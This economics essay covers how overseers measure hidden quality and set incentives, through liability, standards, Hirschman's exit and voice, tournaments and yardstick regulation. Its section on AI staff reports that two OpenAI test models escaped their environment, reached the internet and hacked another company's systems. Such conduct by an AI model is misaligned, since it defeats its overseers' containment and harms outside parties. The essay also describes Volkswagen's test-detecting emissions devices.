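To inform buyers, an overseer has to measure the hidden quality and publish it in a form people can use, but it doesn't have to decide how much of that quality they should want. This works for a hospital's infection rate, but it would backfire for New York's car inspections, because drivers would use a public list of stations that pass nearly every car to choose where to go.

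To impose liability, a court must establish after the event that harm occurred, who caused it and how large it was, but it need not know in advance how the firm should have prevented it. However, much harm cannot be traced. If victims can prove only one case in ten, the firm must pay ten times the harm in that case to face the full expected cost. In Tsoy's model, safety is the same whether the law puts a given liability on the provider or the agencies, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. Adding new liability increases safety if more training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise it may reduce safety, because it makes the whole business less profitable.

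Firms may also avoid liability in ways the overseer did not intend. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased rating agencies' legal risk for inaccurate ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found no evidence that the ratings became more accurate. Instead, the agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. An agency that expects trouble for missing a default, but not for underrating a sound company, has reason to rate companies too low. Some evidence from government ratings is more encouraging. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, the smaller agency DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient as it expanded, but pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

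Minimum standards require the overseer to know the most beforehand, because it has to decide what level is safe enough and find a test that the firm cannot fool. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* recounts how Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that could detect a laboratory test and change how the cars behaved. The researchers it interviewed found that carmakers facing fiercer competition were more likely to cheat. Tsoy finds that, with perfect enforcement, a minimum level of safety never reduces investment in safety, but warns that a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy notes that in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, where a single firm buys from the provider, weak rules could instead make safety worse.

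Competition weakened enforcement of New York's existing standard. The state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on its stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. An undercover check requires little knowledge of how a station works, because the inspector brings in a car with a known fault and sees whether it passes. An undercover programme in Salt Lake City in 2001 caught nearly 10% of stations testing one car in place of another.

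A state can also test the cars itself, as some do. Nobody then gains a customer by passing a dirty car, but the state gives up the better service, lower costs and wider choice that led most states to use private stations.

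## Exit and voice as signs of decline

When a car fails its emissions test and the owner goes elsewhere the following year, the garage can't tell whether he resented the result, found a cheaper mechanic or moved away. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory on this uncertainty in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He assumed that every firm, political party and state sometimes performs worse than it could, and asked how its managers find out in time to recover. They can learn from people who leave (exit) or from people who stay and try to change things (voice).

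A baker whose sales fall knows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the bread, the queue or a new bus route. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, an essay on Hirschman's book, describes the signals from exit as ambiguous for this reason, and voice as "rich in information". A customer who complains that the loaves have been sour since Tuesday gives the baker most of what he needs to find the fault.

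Complaining takes time, and the seller can ignore it. Hirschman's term "voice" covers complaints to managers, appeals to someone above them, and protests meant to rouse public opinion. He expected people to use voice most where a purchase is large or a seller has few buyers, because one complaint then has some chance of changing things. Employees can use it too, and they often see things that customers and regulators cannot.

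### Notice and time to recover

Hirschman argued that a firm recovers best when it has a mix of alert customers, who leave soon after quality drops, and inert ones, who stay. Managers learn of the problem when the alert customers leave, and the money from the inert ones keeps the firm going while managers fix it. The bakery from earlier earns 2 on each loaf after ingredients and pays 1,800 a day in fixed costs. Suppose its oven develops a fault, the baker has savings of 3,000, and he needs ten days to find and repair the fault.

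| Customers who leave | Loaves sold a day | Daily profit or loss | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | +180 | The baker puts it down to the weather |
| 20% | 800 | −200 | Savings last 15 days, long enough for the repair |
| 60% | 400 | −1,000 | Savings last 3 days, and the bakery closes |

If every customer compared all the bakeries each morning, as buyers do in textbook models of competition, a bakery with a faulty oven would close before the baker could fix it. That may not matter if another bakery is already better, but it matters more when the organization is expensive to replace, like a hospital or a railway.

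Exit may also fail to reveal decline. If every bakery in town buys the same bad flour, each may lose 200 customers to the others and gain 200 from them. Sales stay level while customers keep switching in search of better bread that nobody sells. Hirschman thought these customers might be better off with a single supplier, because they would stop searching and start complaining. Exit, like yardstick comparison, is therefore a reliable sign of decline only when the organizations being compared do not share the same fault.

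### When the critics leave first

Hirschman developed much of this theory to explain why Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly in the 1960s, even though losing traffic to trucks should have pushed it to improve. The lost traffic included peanuts that had to travel some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports, a distance over which a railway should have the advantage with bulky cargo.

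Hirschman argued that losing customers did not worry the railway's managers much because they could rely on the treasury to cover their losses. An angry public with no other way to move its goods might have worried them more. But competition from trucks had already drawn away the shippers who most needed good service and would have complained loudest. Hirschman had no similar railway without truck competition to compare it with, so the case illustrates his mechanism but does not prove it.

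He saw the same danger in schools. Suppose a private school costs 100 more a month than the state school, and the state school's teaching gets worse by four points on some scale. A family that values each point at 30 a month loses 120 by staying, so it pays for the private school. A family that values each point at 10 loses 40 and stays. The parents who care most about teaching leave first, so the state school loses people who would have complained at meetings.

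Hirschman used the term "lazy monopoly" for an organization that would rather lose its demanding customers than improve, and he noted that it may even want to give its critics a way out. His political example was Latin American rulers who were happy to see their opponents go into exile. A regulator who sees that dissatisfied customers are free to leave may therefore conclude that the market is working when it is mainly sparing managers from complaints.

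### Loyalty and the threat to leave

In Hirschman's account, loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. This gives voice time to work, because a loyal member who dislikes what is happening will first try to change it. But too much loyalty weakens voice, which works best when the people using it could credibly leave. Managers have less reason to listen if they know that nobody will ever leave.

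A good alternative makes a complaint more forceful, but it also makes complaining less worthwhile because leaving is easier. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, modeled this tension as a game between an organization's leaders and its members. Members can take on the burden of organizing, which gives them a say in setting policy. Otherwise the leaders decide alone and need only offer enough to keep people from leaving.

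In a simplified version with invented numbers, members and leaders have 100 to share if the members stay. Without voice, members get only what leaving would be worth to them. Using voice also gets them half of the rest of the 100, but they lose 30 by organizing.

| What leaving is worth to members | Their share without voice | Their share with voice | Gain from voice | Do they organize? | Leaders keep |
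|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 | Yes | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 | No | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 90 | 10 | No | 20 |

Voice would win members the most in the bottom row, where their alternative is best, but they have the least reason to organize there because leaders must already make large concessions to keep them from leaving. Leaders do best in the middle row. They keep more there than when members have a poor alternative, because a moderately good one is just enough to stop members from organizing. This is why a lazy monopoly lets its critics leave.

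### East Germany in 1989

For years East Germany seemed to confirm that exit weakens voice. Millions moved to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Afterwards the government expelled some of its critics, and West Germany paid for the release of political prisoners. Dissidents in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary had no second national state ready to receive them, and those countries produced stronger opposition movements.

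In 1989 exit and voice grew together in East Germany. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September, and tens of thousands left. In Leipzig some demonstrators chanted that they wanted to get out, and others answered that they were staying. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched there, and a month later the government opened the Berlin Wall.

Hirschman revised his account in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). East Germans had once planned their departures in private. In 1989 those leaving met in crowded embassies and on trains, and people at home could watch them on Western television. The size of the exodus shocked citizens who had stayed loyal, and many of them spoke up for the first time. Hirschman concluded that exit can undermine voice or prompt it, depending on circumstances.

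In the bargaining example, this corresponds to a lower cost of organizing. If people discover that their neighbours are equally unhappy, and the cost drops from 30 to 20, members whose alternative is worth 50 will organize after all. Soviet troops also stayed in their barracks that autumn, so exit was not the only thing that changed. But the case shows that it matters whether other people can see the exit and understand the reason for it.

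### A statement from 1,134 employees

By July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that two AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's systems. This showed outsiders that its safeguards had failed, but not whether people inside the industry saw the episode as a freak accident or a sign of what was coming.

About a week later, on 28 July, staff of several competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon more than 1,200. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities growing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive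 pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

This is voice in Hirschman's sense, but the signatories addressed it to a government rather than to their managers. That fits the problem they described, because a researcher worried about the pressure to race cannot escape it by moving to a rival under the same pressure, just as the townspeople could not escape the bad flour by changing bakeries. Staff turnover at a single company would not have revealed the problem.

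Outsiders could hardly have learned from test results that so many insiders at rival companies were willing to sign this description of their own industry. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later became chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. The crowds in Leipzig had a similar effect.

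The signatures are less clear evidence of what each person believes. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, took them as proof that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of what might follow. But he also praised the wording because people could sign it without accepting any particular view of the danger, which makes it hard to infer fear from a signature. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam said he did not know what form the tools should take.

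Many of them also risked little by signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, so junior researchers at either company were endorsing a view their own leaders had publicly backed. In a later article on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman admitted that he had treated voice too simply as a cost, when it can sometimes be a benefit. The number of names is therefore better evidence of how widely people hold the view than of how much they would sacrifice for it. The statement also doesn't name any company that had cut corners or include a threat to resign.

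OpenAI said that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development". The employees might have persuaded their managers, but the managers might equally have had little to lose by agreeing, because the request was for a government to act and any resulting rules would bind their rivals too. The second explanation seems more plausible to me for Anthropic and OpenAI, since some of their managers had signed the request themselves.

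### A resignation at Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

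If Coxon had left quietly, outsiders would have learned almost nothing, because researchers often change jobs. Instead, he posted his reasons. He claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, and he compared the two companies from the inside. The Indian Express' *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic understands the stakes and races anyway. A model's test scores don't show such things, but his account is one man's impressions, and he did not name the people whose fears he described.

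Jacob Coxon's account contains less about misconduct than the headlines might suggest. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years at the lab, but he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried that companies under growing pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. An overseer could not punish Anthropic on this evidence, but would have a reason to check those steps before the pressure increased.

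Sceptics suspect AI companies of talking up the dangers to make their products seem powerful. Coxon could answer them better than most because he left before his shares vested at six months, so he had no stake in a higher valuation. The six-month vesting rule also makes new employees less likely to resign, though they might be the first to notice something odd. Giving up shares makes an early leaver's warning more believable, but it does not make their forecasts more accurate.

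Hirschman's Nigerian case suggests that such departures can do harm. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and Coxon's comparison is what one would expect if the people most worried about safety had moved from one to the other. The comparison could also reflect differences in hiring, or which colleagues he happened to talk to. If worried employees do tend to leave, their old employer hears fewer objections, and in this case the founders' departure also created another competitor in the race.

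A researcher who quits a laboratory, unlike someone who leaves a bakery, also still has to live with what it builds. Hirschman discussed this problem for organizations whose decisions affect everybody. Members may stay on the grounds that things would be worse without them, and he thought people could use this reasoning to excuse staying far too long. He pointed to officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in the Johnson administration, where colleagues came to expect their dissent and discount it. Coxon attributes a similar argument to Anthropic as a whole, that if it does not build advanced AI first, somebody less careful will. Hirschman thought that for someone who rejects the argument for staying, exit means resigning in protest and continuing the fight from outside.

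Coxon did this by urging researchers who remained at the laboratories to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He suggested agreements between rivals on the pace of development, or a temporary ban on some capability improvements. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his warning. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science research, which aims to make models act as their developers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

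Here exit prompted voice, as it had in Leipzig, though from two people rather than 70,000. Hubinger's reply is arguably more informative than the resignation, because he has a senior job in the relevant field and was speaking about a company he still worked for. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon's warning had reached someone who could propose rules for every company at once, which no single laboratory could do by listening to its own staff.

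## Tournaments and relative performance evaluation

Customers who leave a bakery and researchers who resign from a laboratory put pressure on those organizations without measuring their work very precisely. An overseer who can measure results and set pay can apply pressure directly by paying people according to how they perform relative to others. Economists have mostly studied this inside firms, where the overseer is an employer.

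Suppose a national sales office employs two people in one region, with similar territories. The office sees what each of them sells and nothing else. Each person's sales are

result = effort + common shock + individual luck

Here the common shock might be a regional slump, and individual luck might be a big customer moving out of one territory. Effort means anything the salesperson can do, at some sacrifice, to sell more, and it is measured by the sales it produces. The sales equation has the same form as the water company's cost equation, with effort in place of slack.

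### How large a prize

The simplest comparison is a contest with one prize for the higher seller and another for the lower. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out how much effort such a contest produces. Call the prizes W1 and W2. The margin of victory makes no difference to either. The first salesperson wins if

own effort − rival's effort > rival's luck − own luck

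The common shock cancels out, as the weather did for the two water companies. If a slump takes 5 off both people's sales, their ranking does not change, and the office does not need to know about the slump.

A little more effort pays off only when it turns a narrow defeat into a narrow win, so its value depends on how often the two would otherwise come out almost level. Lazear and Rosen write this as g(0), the probability density of a tie when both work equally hard. Each contestant raises effort until

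marginal cost of effort = (W1 − W2) × g(0)

Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. Adding the same sum to both prizes makes more people want to enter the contest, but nobody in it works harder.

The office wants people to work until the cost to them of one more unit of effort equals its value, V. The efficient gap is therefore V / g(0). If each person's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then g(0) is 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.28/σ. With V and σ both equal to 1, the efficient gap is 2√π, about 3.5.

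An extra 0.1 of effort produces sales worth 0.1 and raises the salesperson's chance of winning from 50% to about 52.8%. With a prize gap of 3.5, that 2.8-point increase is worth about 0.1 to the salesperson, the same amount the office gains. If the standard deviation of luck doubles to 2, the same effort adds only 1.4 percentage points, so the gap has to double to about 7.1.

To calculate the prizes, suppose that effort e costs the salesperson e²/2, so that the efficient effort is 1, and that each territory would yield sales of 10 with no effort. Average sales are then 11, and an office that just breaks even pays the winner 12.77 and the loser 9.23. In effect, each contestant stakes 1.77 of expected earnings and the winner takes both stakes. Lazear and Rosen used this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills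 have not changed. The president's salary gives all the vice-presidents a reason to work.

A contest also needs a certain amount of luck. If σ is only 0.25, the formula gives a gap of 0.89. A 50% chance of winning that gap is worth 0.44, while the effort costs 0.5, so either contestant would do better to stop working and accept the lower prize. The other could then win with less effort too, so the calculation that produced the gap no longer holds.

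Luck with a higher variance does not always reduce effort in a tournament. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, compare luck that clusters around zero with luck that clusters at its two extremes. The variance is three times as large in the second case, but two contestants work equally hard in both because they are equally likely to finish nearly tied.

### When comparison helps

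Lazear and Rosen proved that if the salespeople do not mind risk, a contest leads to the same effort as paying them V for every unit sold, so the office gains nothing by holding one. The contest has an advantage if the office can see who sold more but not how much. Lazear and Rosen therefore expected contests among executives and piece rates among sales staff, whose output is easy to count.

Most people do mind risk, and they want higher average pay if luck affects their earnings. The office therefore wants to base pay on a measure with as little luck in it as possible. Let it judge each salesperson on

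own result − w × rival's result

where w is a weight it chooses. If the common shock has variance C and each person's luck has variance S, the variance of the noise in this measure is

(1 − w)² × C + (1 + w²) × S

Setting w to 0 judges each person alone, and setting it to 1 subtracts the rival's whole result. In the table, S is 1.

| How the office judges a salesperson | Noise variance if C = 9 | Noise variance if C = 0.25 |
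|---|---|---|
| Own result alone | 10 | 1.25 |
| Own result minus one rival's | 2 | 2 |
| Own result minus the best share of one rival's | 1.9 (w = 0.9) | 1.2 (w = 0.2) |
| Own result minus the average of ten rivals' | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Subtracting a rival's result from a person's own removes the shock common to both but adds the rival's luck. With a single rival, this makes the measure less noisy only if the variance of the common shock, C, is greater than the variance of individual luck, S. If C is 0.25 and S is larger, for example, plain subtraction makes the measure noisier than judging the person alone. The best weight on the rival's result is C / (C + S), which is positive whenever there is any common shock, so the result is then always of some use.

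Averaging the results of ten rivals removes most of their individual luck, so subtracting that average from a contestant's own result gives a better measure of performance even when the common shock is small. The rivals' luck must be independent, since ten copies of the same contestant would count as one. Yardstick competition relies on the same subtraction.

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, proved in general that without a common shock, a well-designed individual contract always beats a contest. Their proof starts from any contest and improves on it. In the sales example, someone who sells 12, one more than expected, would beat an equally hard-working rival 84% of the time. The office can instead promise 12.21 for sales of 12, which is that person's average pay in the contest, and do the same for every other level of sales. Extra effort then raises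 expected pay by exactly as much as before, but earnings no longer depend on whether the rival had a good month. People therefore accept lower average pay for the same work, and the office keeps the difference.

A contest outperforms individual contracts when the common shock varies widely enough. As the shock becomes more variable, pay under an individual contract reflects effort less, until the best such contract is flat pay, which gives no incentive for effort. A contest works as well as before because the shock doesn't affect the contestants' ranking. Green and Stokey showed that, with enough contestants, a principal who pays by rank does as well as one who can observe the shock.

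Lazear and Rosen had found examples that seem to contradict the first of these results. In one, with no common shock, risk-averse workers with an outside income of 100 preferred a contest to a piece rate when the variance of luck was 1 but not when it was 3. But Lazear and Rosen compared the contest with a piece rate that paid the same amount for every unit, while Green and Stokey allowed any individual contract, including one that limits how far pay falls in very bad months.

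### Rank and information

The Finnish economist Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize for work on contracts, explained these results with his informativeness principle, under which an additional signal is worth using if and only if it provides more information about what the agent did. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) illustrates the principle with burglary insurance. If locking the door affects whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes, the customer should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest in full, because the size of the loss provides no further information about whether the door was locked.

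A rival's sales are evidence about a market slump, so it can be sensible to base people's pay partly on them, even though accountants often hold that pay should depend only on what a person can control. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) concluded that relative evaluation is useful only for extracting information, and that "competition per se is worthless".

On this view, paying by rank wastes information. A salesperson who wins by 0.1 and one who wins by 5 get the same prize, although the second result is much stronger evidence of effort. Green and Stokey report Holmström's finding that, in models like this one, the group's average result contains all the information about the common shock, so the best contract for each person needs only that average and the person's own result. The loss from using rank can be large with two contestants, but it almost disappears in a very large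 field, because a person's rank then shows quite accurately how far above or below average their result was.

Holmström's conclusion depends on a model in which the principal already knows what effort can achieve and all the agents stay in business. It therefore does not affect Hayek's argument about discovery or Alchian's about survival.

Even where the common shock is large, removing it from pay completely may be a mistake. Holmström gives the example of oil executives, whose companies' profits rise and fall with the price of oil. Shareholders want these executives to respond to the price, even though it doesn't reflect their effort. Paying them relative to other oil companies would answer critics who object that a rising price enriches them for nothing, but it would also give them less reason to consider the price when deciding how much to invest.

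### Golfers, chicken growers and fruit pickers

Golf is well suited to testing the theory because the prizes and scores are public. *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?* (Ehrenberg and Bognanno, 1990) used 39 tournaments from the 1984 men's tour in the United States. The winner took 18% of the prize money, the runner-up 10.8% and third place 6.8%. In a typical tournament with $400,000 in prizes, moving from third to second was worth $16,000, compared with $400 for moving from 23rd to 22nd.

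Ehrenberg and Bognanno found that an extra $100,000 of total prize money in a golf tournament was associated with scores 1.1 strokes lower over the four rounds, after allowing for the course, the weather and the quality of the players. A day of bad weather, a shock common to all players, raised scores by more than two strokes, about twice the effect of the prize money, but left the players' ranking largely unchanged. Prize money made almost no difference in the first two rounds. Ehrenberg and Bognanno suggest that professionals can concentrate well enough when fresh and need the incentive when they are tired.

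A separate analysis covered only the final round, where a player's position determines how much a better score is worth. Players for whom a better score was worth one standard deviation more than average scored 1.0 to 1.7 strokes lower. This held only for players already guaranteed entry to the following year's tournaments. The others were also playing for that entry, so the prize money may not have measured what was at stake for them.

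The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The estimate of 1.1 strokes draws on many players but only 39 tournaments, and when Ehrenberg and Bognanno averaged the scores within each tournament, it was on the edge of statistical significance. The final-round result depends on correcting for the fact that a player's position reflects how he has been playing, and many of the estimates change sign without that correction. In *The Incentive Effects of Tournaments Revisited* (1990), they found similar effects on the 1987 European tour, which makes it less likely that the 1984 results were an accident of that season.

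American poultry companies contract with growers to raise their chickens, and the payment per pound depends on how a grower's results compare with the average of a group. In *Testing the Theory of Tournaments*, Knoeber and Thurman (1994) used data on growers under contest-like pay and under a scheme with smoothly varying rates to test three predictions. The theory predicts that changing prizes without changing the gaps between them will not affect performance, that abler growers will take fewer risks when competing against less able ones, and that companies will handicap unequal growers or avoid mixing them. The evidence was consistent with all three predictions.

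Chicken growing should suit comparison well, because hot weather and disease affect many farms at once. Levy and Vukina estimated that shocks common to all farms vary more than all other shocks combined. But many growers have complained about contest pay, and some have wanted legislators to ban it. One possible reason is that the company supplies the chicks and the feed. If a farm gets a weak batch, its grower blames the company for a low rank, and the comparison cannot distinguish a weak batch from low effort.

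*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) compares two ways of paying the same fruit pickers on a British farm, who worked side by side, unlike golfers or chicken growers. Under relative pay, a picker who worked faster raised the average and so lowered everyone else's rate. Under a piece rate, nobody's speed affected anyone else's pay. The workers picked considerably less under relative pay. They held back most when friends were working nearby, but only where they could see one another, so kindness alone does not explain the difference.

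### Collusion and sabotage

The sales example explains the pickers' behaviour. If two people each put in an effort of 1, each wins half the time, and the effort lowers each one's payoff by 0.5. If they agree to put in none, each still wins half the time and avoids that loss. The office pays the same prizes, and the ranking looks the same as before.

Either contestant could break the agreement, and one who secretly works at the best level against an idle rival gains about 0.4. Collusion therefore lasts only if contestants can see what the others are doing and can punish cheating, even if only by being unfriendly.

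Relative pay can also lead rivals who dislike each other to sabotage one another. When pay depends on the difference between two results, taking 1 off the rival's result is worth as much as adding 1 to one's own. A salesperson who can easily do that by not passing on a message from the rival's customer will do it. Even rivals who do no harm have no reason to help each other. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together damages cooperation or invites collusion. Ehrenberg and Bognanno likewise doubt that contest pay suits executives who can undermine one another.

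The more weight a rival's result gets, the more a worker gains from sabotage. If the office subtracts a fifth of the rival's sales from the worker's own, a sale the rival loses is worth a fifth as much to the worker as an extra sale. If it subtracts the average sales of ten people, a sale lost by any one of them is worth a tenth as much. In a contest, a smaller prize gap also makes sabotage less attractive, but it reduces effort too.

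### Gambling to catch up

Lazear and Rosen assumed that contestants cannot choose how much luck affects their results, but golfers can. They may aim down the middle of the fairway or try to cut across a bend in the course, where a bad shot loses more strokes.

Suppose a salesperson expects to finish 1 behind a stronger rival, and the standard deviation of each one's luck is 1. The weaker one wins 24% of the time. A risky plan, such as dropping the regular customers to pursue one huge order, raises the standard deviation of that person's luck to 3 and lowers expected sales by 0.5. The chance of winning rises to 32%, and in a contest a disastrous defeat is no worse for the salesperson than a narrow one. A risk-neutral salesperson on a piece rate would reject the plan because it lowers expected sales, which also hurts the office. In a contest, the person who is behind is the most tempted to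 gamble.

The stronger rival has the opposite incentive and will avoid risk, as Knoeber and Thurman found among the more able chicken growers. When an overseer sees very uneven results from one contestant, the prize may therefore be the cause.

### Unequal contestants

Effort depends on how likely a near tie is, so it falls when everyone can guess who will win. If the stronger contestant expects to finish 2 ahead, the probability density of a tie is 37% of its value between equals, and if the expected lead is 3, it is 11%. The reward for extra effort falls by the same proportion for both contestants, since the favourite can relax and the outsider has little hope of winning.

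Scores on the American golf tour show something similar over a season. The 30 highest earners qualify for the Tour Championship. According to NC State, players tended to ease off once their place was safe, while those near the cut-off worked harder and played better late in the season.

An organizer who knows the contestants' abilities can restore the incentive by increasing the gap between prizes or by giving the weaker contestant a head start. If the stronger contestant's expected lead is 2, the efficient prize gap is 9.6 with no head start, 4.6 with a head start of 1, and 3.5 with a head start of 2, the same as for evenly matched contestants. Lazear and Rosen found that when people can choose which contests to enter, the head start settles at about half the difference in ability. The stronger contestant keeps an edge because they contribute more output.

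When contestants are unequal, more luck can also make the result less predictable and so give both of them more reason to work. With fixed prizes and an expected lead of 2, raising σ from 1 to 1.4 makes a near tie about a sixth more likely. Between equals, the same change would reduce effort.

These remedies are not available if only the contestants know how able they are. Lazear and Rosen showed that weaker workers would all rather enter the contest meant for stronger ones, where the prizes are higher, and that mixing the two groups makes one work too hard and the other too little. Firms respond by requiring credentials or past results for entry. Piece rates do not need this sorting, because each worker's pay depends only on their own output.

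## How yardstick competition works

A sales office can compare two people who sell the same thing, but a regulator often has a single supplier in each district, and that supplier's customers cannot go elsewhere.

Suppose households in a district buy 8 units of water a year whatever the price, and each unit costs the company 20. By hunting for leaks and renegotiating contracts, the managers can bring the unit cost down to c, which takes a yearly outlay of

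(20 − c)² / 2

Cutting the unit cost by 1 costs 0.5 a year, cutting it by 8 costs 32, and cutting it by 10 costs 50. Each cut of 1 saves 8 a year, but after a total cut of x, the next cut of 1 costs about x. Further cuts therefore save money until x reaches 8, which lowers the unit cost from 20 to 12. The total yearly cost falls from 160 to 128, of which 96 is production and 32 is the cost of the cuts.

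If the regulator reimburses the company for everything it spends, profit is zero whether its cost is 20 or 12, so managers who would rather not argue with contractors stay at 20. If the regulator permanently fixes the price at 20, the company cuts its cost to 12 and keeps the 32 it saves each year, while customers gain nothing. To do better with one company, the regulator would have to know that the company can cut its cost to 12.

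### A price taken from other companies

The economist Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed a way out. The regulator sets each company's price at the average unit cost of the others, and pays it a lump sum equal to the others' average spending on cost reduction. A company's yearly profit is then

8 × (others' cost − own cost) + others' spending − own spending

A company cannot change the two terms that come from the others, so it keeps every saving it makes. If there is one other company, which has already gone to 12 and spends 32, the choices are:

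| Own unit cost | Own spending | Gain or loss on 8 units sold at 12 | Lump sum | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −64 | 32 | −32 |
| 14 | 18 | −16 | 32 | −2 |
| 12 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | +16 | 32 | −2 |

The company does best by matching its neighbour at 12. Customers pay 12, the lump sum covers the spending, and nobody makes an excess profit. A regulator who knew everything would have chosen the same outcome.

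In this example 12 is the best choice whatever the neighbour does, because the quantity is fixed. If households buy more when water is cheaper, the best cut depends on the price, which depends on the neighbour's cost. Armstrong and Sappington report that the efficient result is still the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which all the companies make the same choice and none could gain by changing its choice alone.

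Unlike a tournament, the scheme also takes account of how far one company undercuts another.

### What the regulator has to know

The regulator needs to see each company's actual unit cost and how much each spent to reduce it. It doesn't need to know how much water people would buy at other prices, or how much a company must spend to cut its costs by a given amount. A company acting alone gains nothing by falsifying its figures, because they affect only what the other companies receive.

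The regulator also has to know that the companies are alike, or how they differ. Suppose the second company sits on rock, which adds 3 to its unit cost whatever it does. It starts at 23, makes the same cut of 8 and ends at 15. Without an adjustment, the first company receives a price of 15 and makes a profit of 24 a year, while the second receives 12 and loses 24 a year. The difference in ground is driving the second company towards bankruptcy, even though both companies made the right cuts.

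Shleifer's mechanism can cover firms that differ if the differences are observable. Here the regulator would take 3 off one price and add 3 to the other. Such adjustments are safe only for circumstances that managers cannot change. If the regulator allowed higher prices for companies with old pipes, a company could raise its price by not replacing them.

Profits also depend on luck. A burst main that adds 2 to one company's unit cost lowers its profit by 16 and raises its neighbour's by 16. Armstrong and Sappington note that if companies dislike risk, the full scheme exposes them to too much risk, though the regulator should generally still give some weight to other companies' results.

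The scheme is also weaker if companies learn from one another. Suppose a quarter of any saving spreads to the neighbour. A company that cuts its cost by 4 then lowers the neighbour's cost by 1, so its own price falls by 1. Because each company keeps only three quarters of its saving, it stops at a cut of 6. The best cut would be 10, counting the neighbour's benefit.

### Keeping promises

The loss of 32 for staying at 20 matters only if the company has to bear it. If the regulator steps in with 32 to keep the water running, profit is zero at both 20 and 12, so the managers again gain nothing by moving to 12. They know that a town cannot do without water, just as the managers of the Nigerian railway knew that the treasury would pay. The threat of a loss is believable only if somebody else can take over the pipes while the old owners lose their money.

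The regulator faces the opposite temptation once a company has done well. With the pipes already in the ground, it could set a price of 12 and leave out the 32. Investors who expect this will not put up the money. Armstrong and Sappington therefore say that when the regulator cannot commit itself in advance and savings spread between companies, giving it the power to use yardsticks can leave society worse off.

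Armstrong and Sappington describe several ways to make such promises more credible. One is to sell shares in the company to a large part of the population, so that confiscating its returns would anger many voters. But those voters would also object if the regulator let a badly run company fail, so wide ownership may make a promise to let it fail less credible.

Regulators need to make a separate commitment on quality, because comparing costs alone can reward worse service. A company that stops answering its phones at weekends might save 0.5 a unit and keep 4 a year. If its neighbour does the same, both companies' costs fall by 0.5 a unit, the price follows, and the industry looks more efficient in its accounts even though service has got worse. Under any price cap, a company pays the full cost of better service but cannot charge customers what it is worth to them. Regulators therefore often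 add rewards and penalties for quality, which means that someone has to measure the service and decide what it is worth.

### When both companies stay at 20

So far each company has acted alone. If both stay at 20 and spend nothing, each receives a price of 20 and no lump sum, and neither loses anything. The table shows one company's yearly profit.

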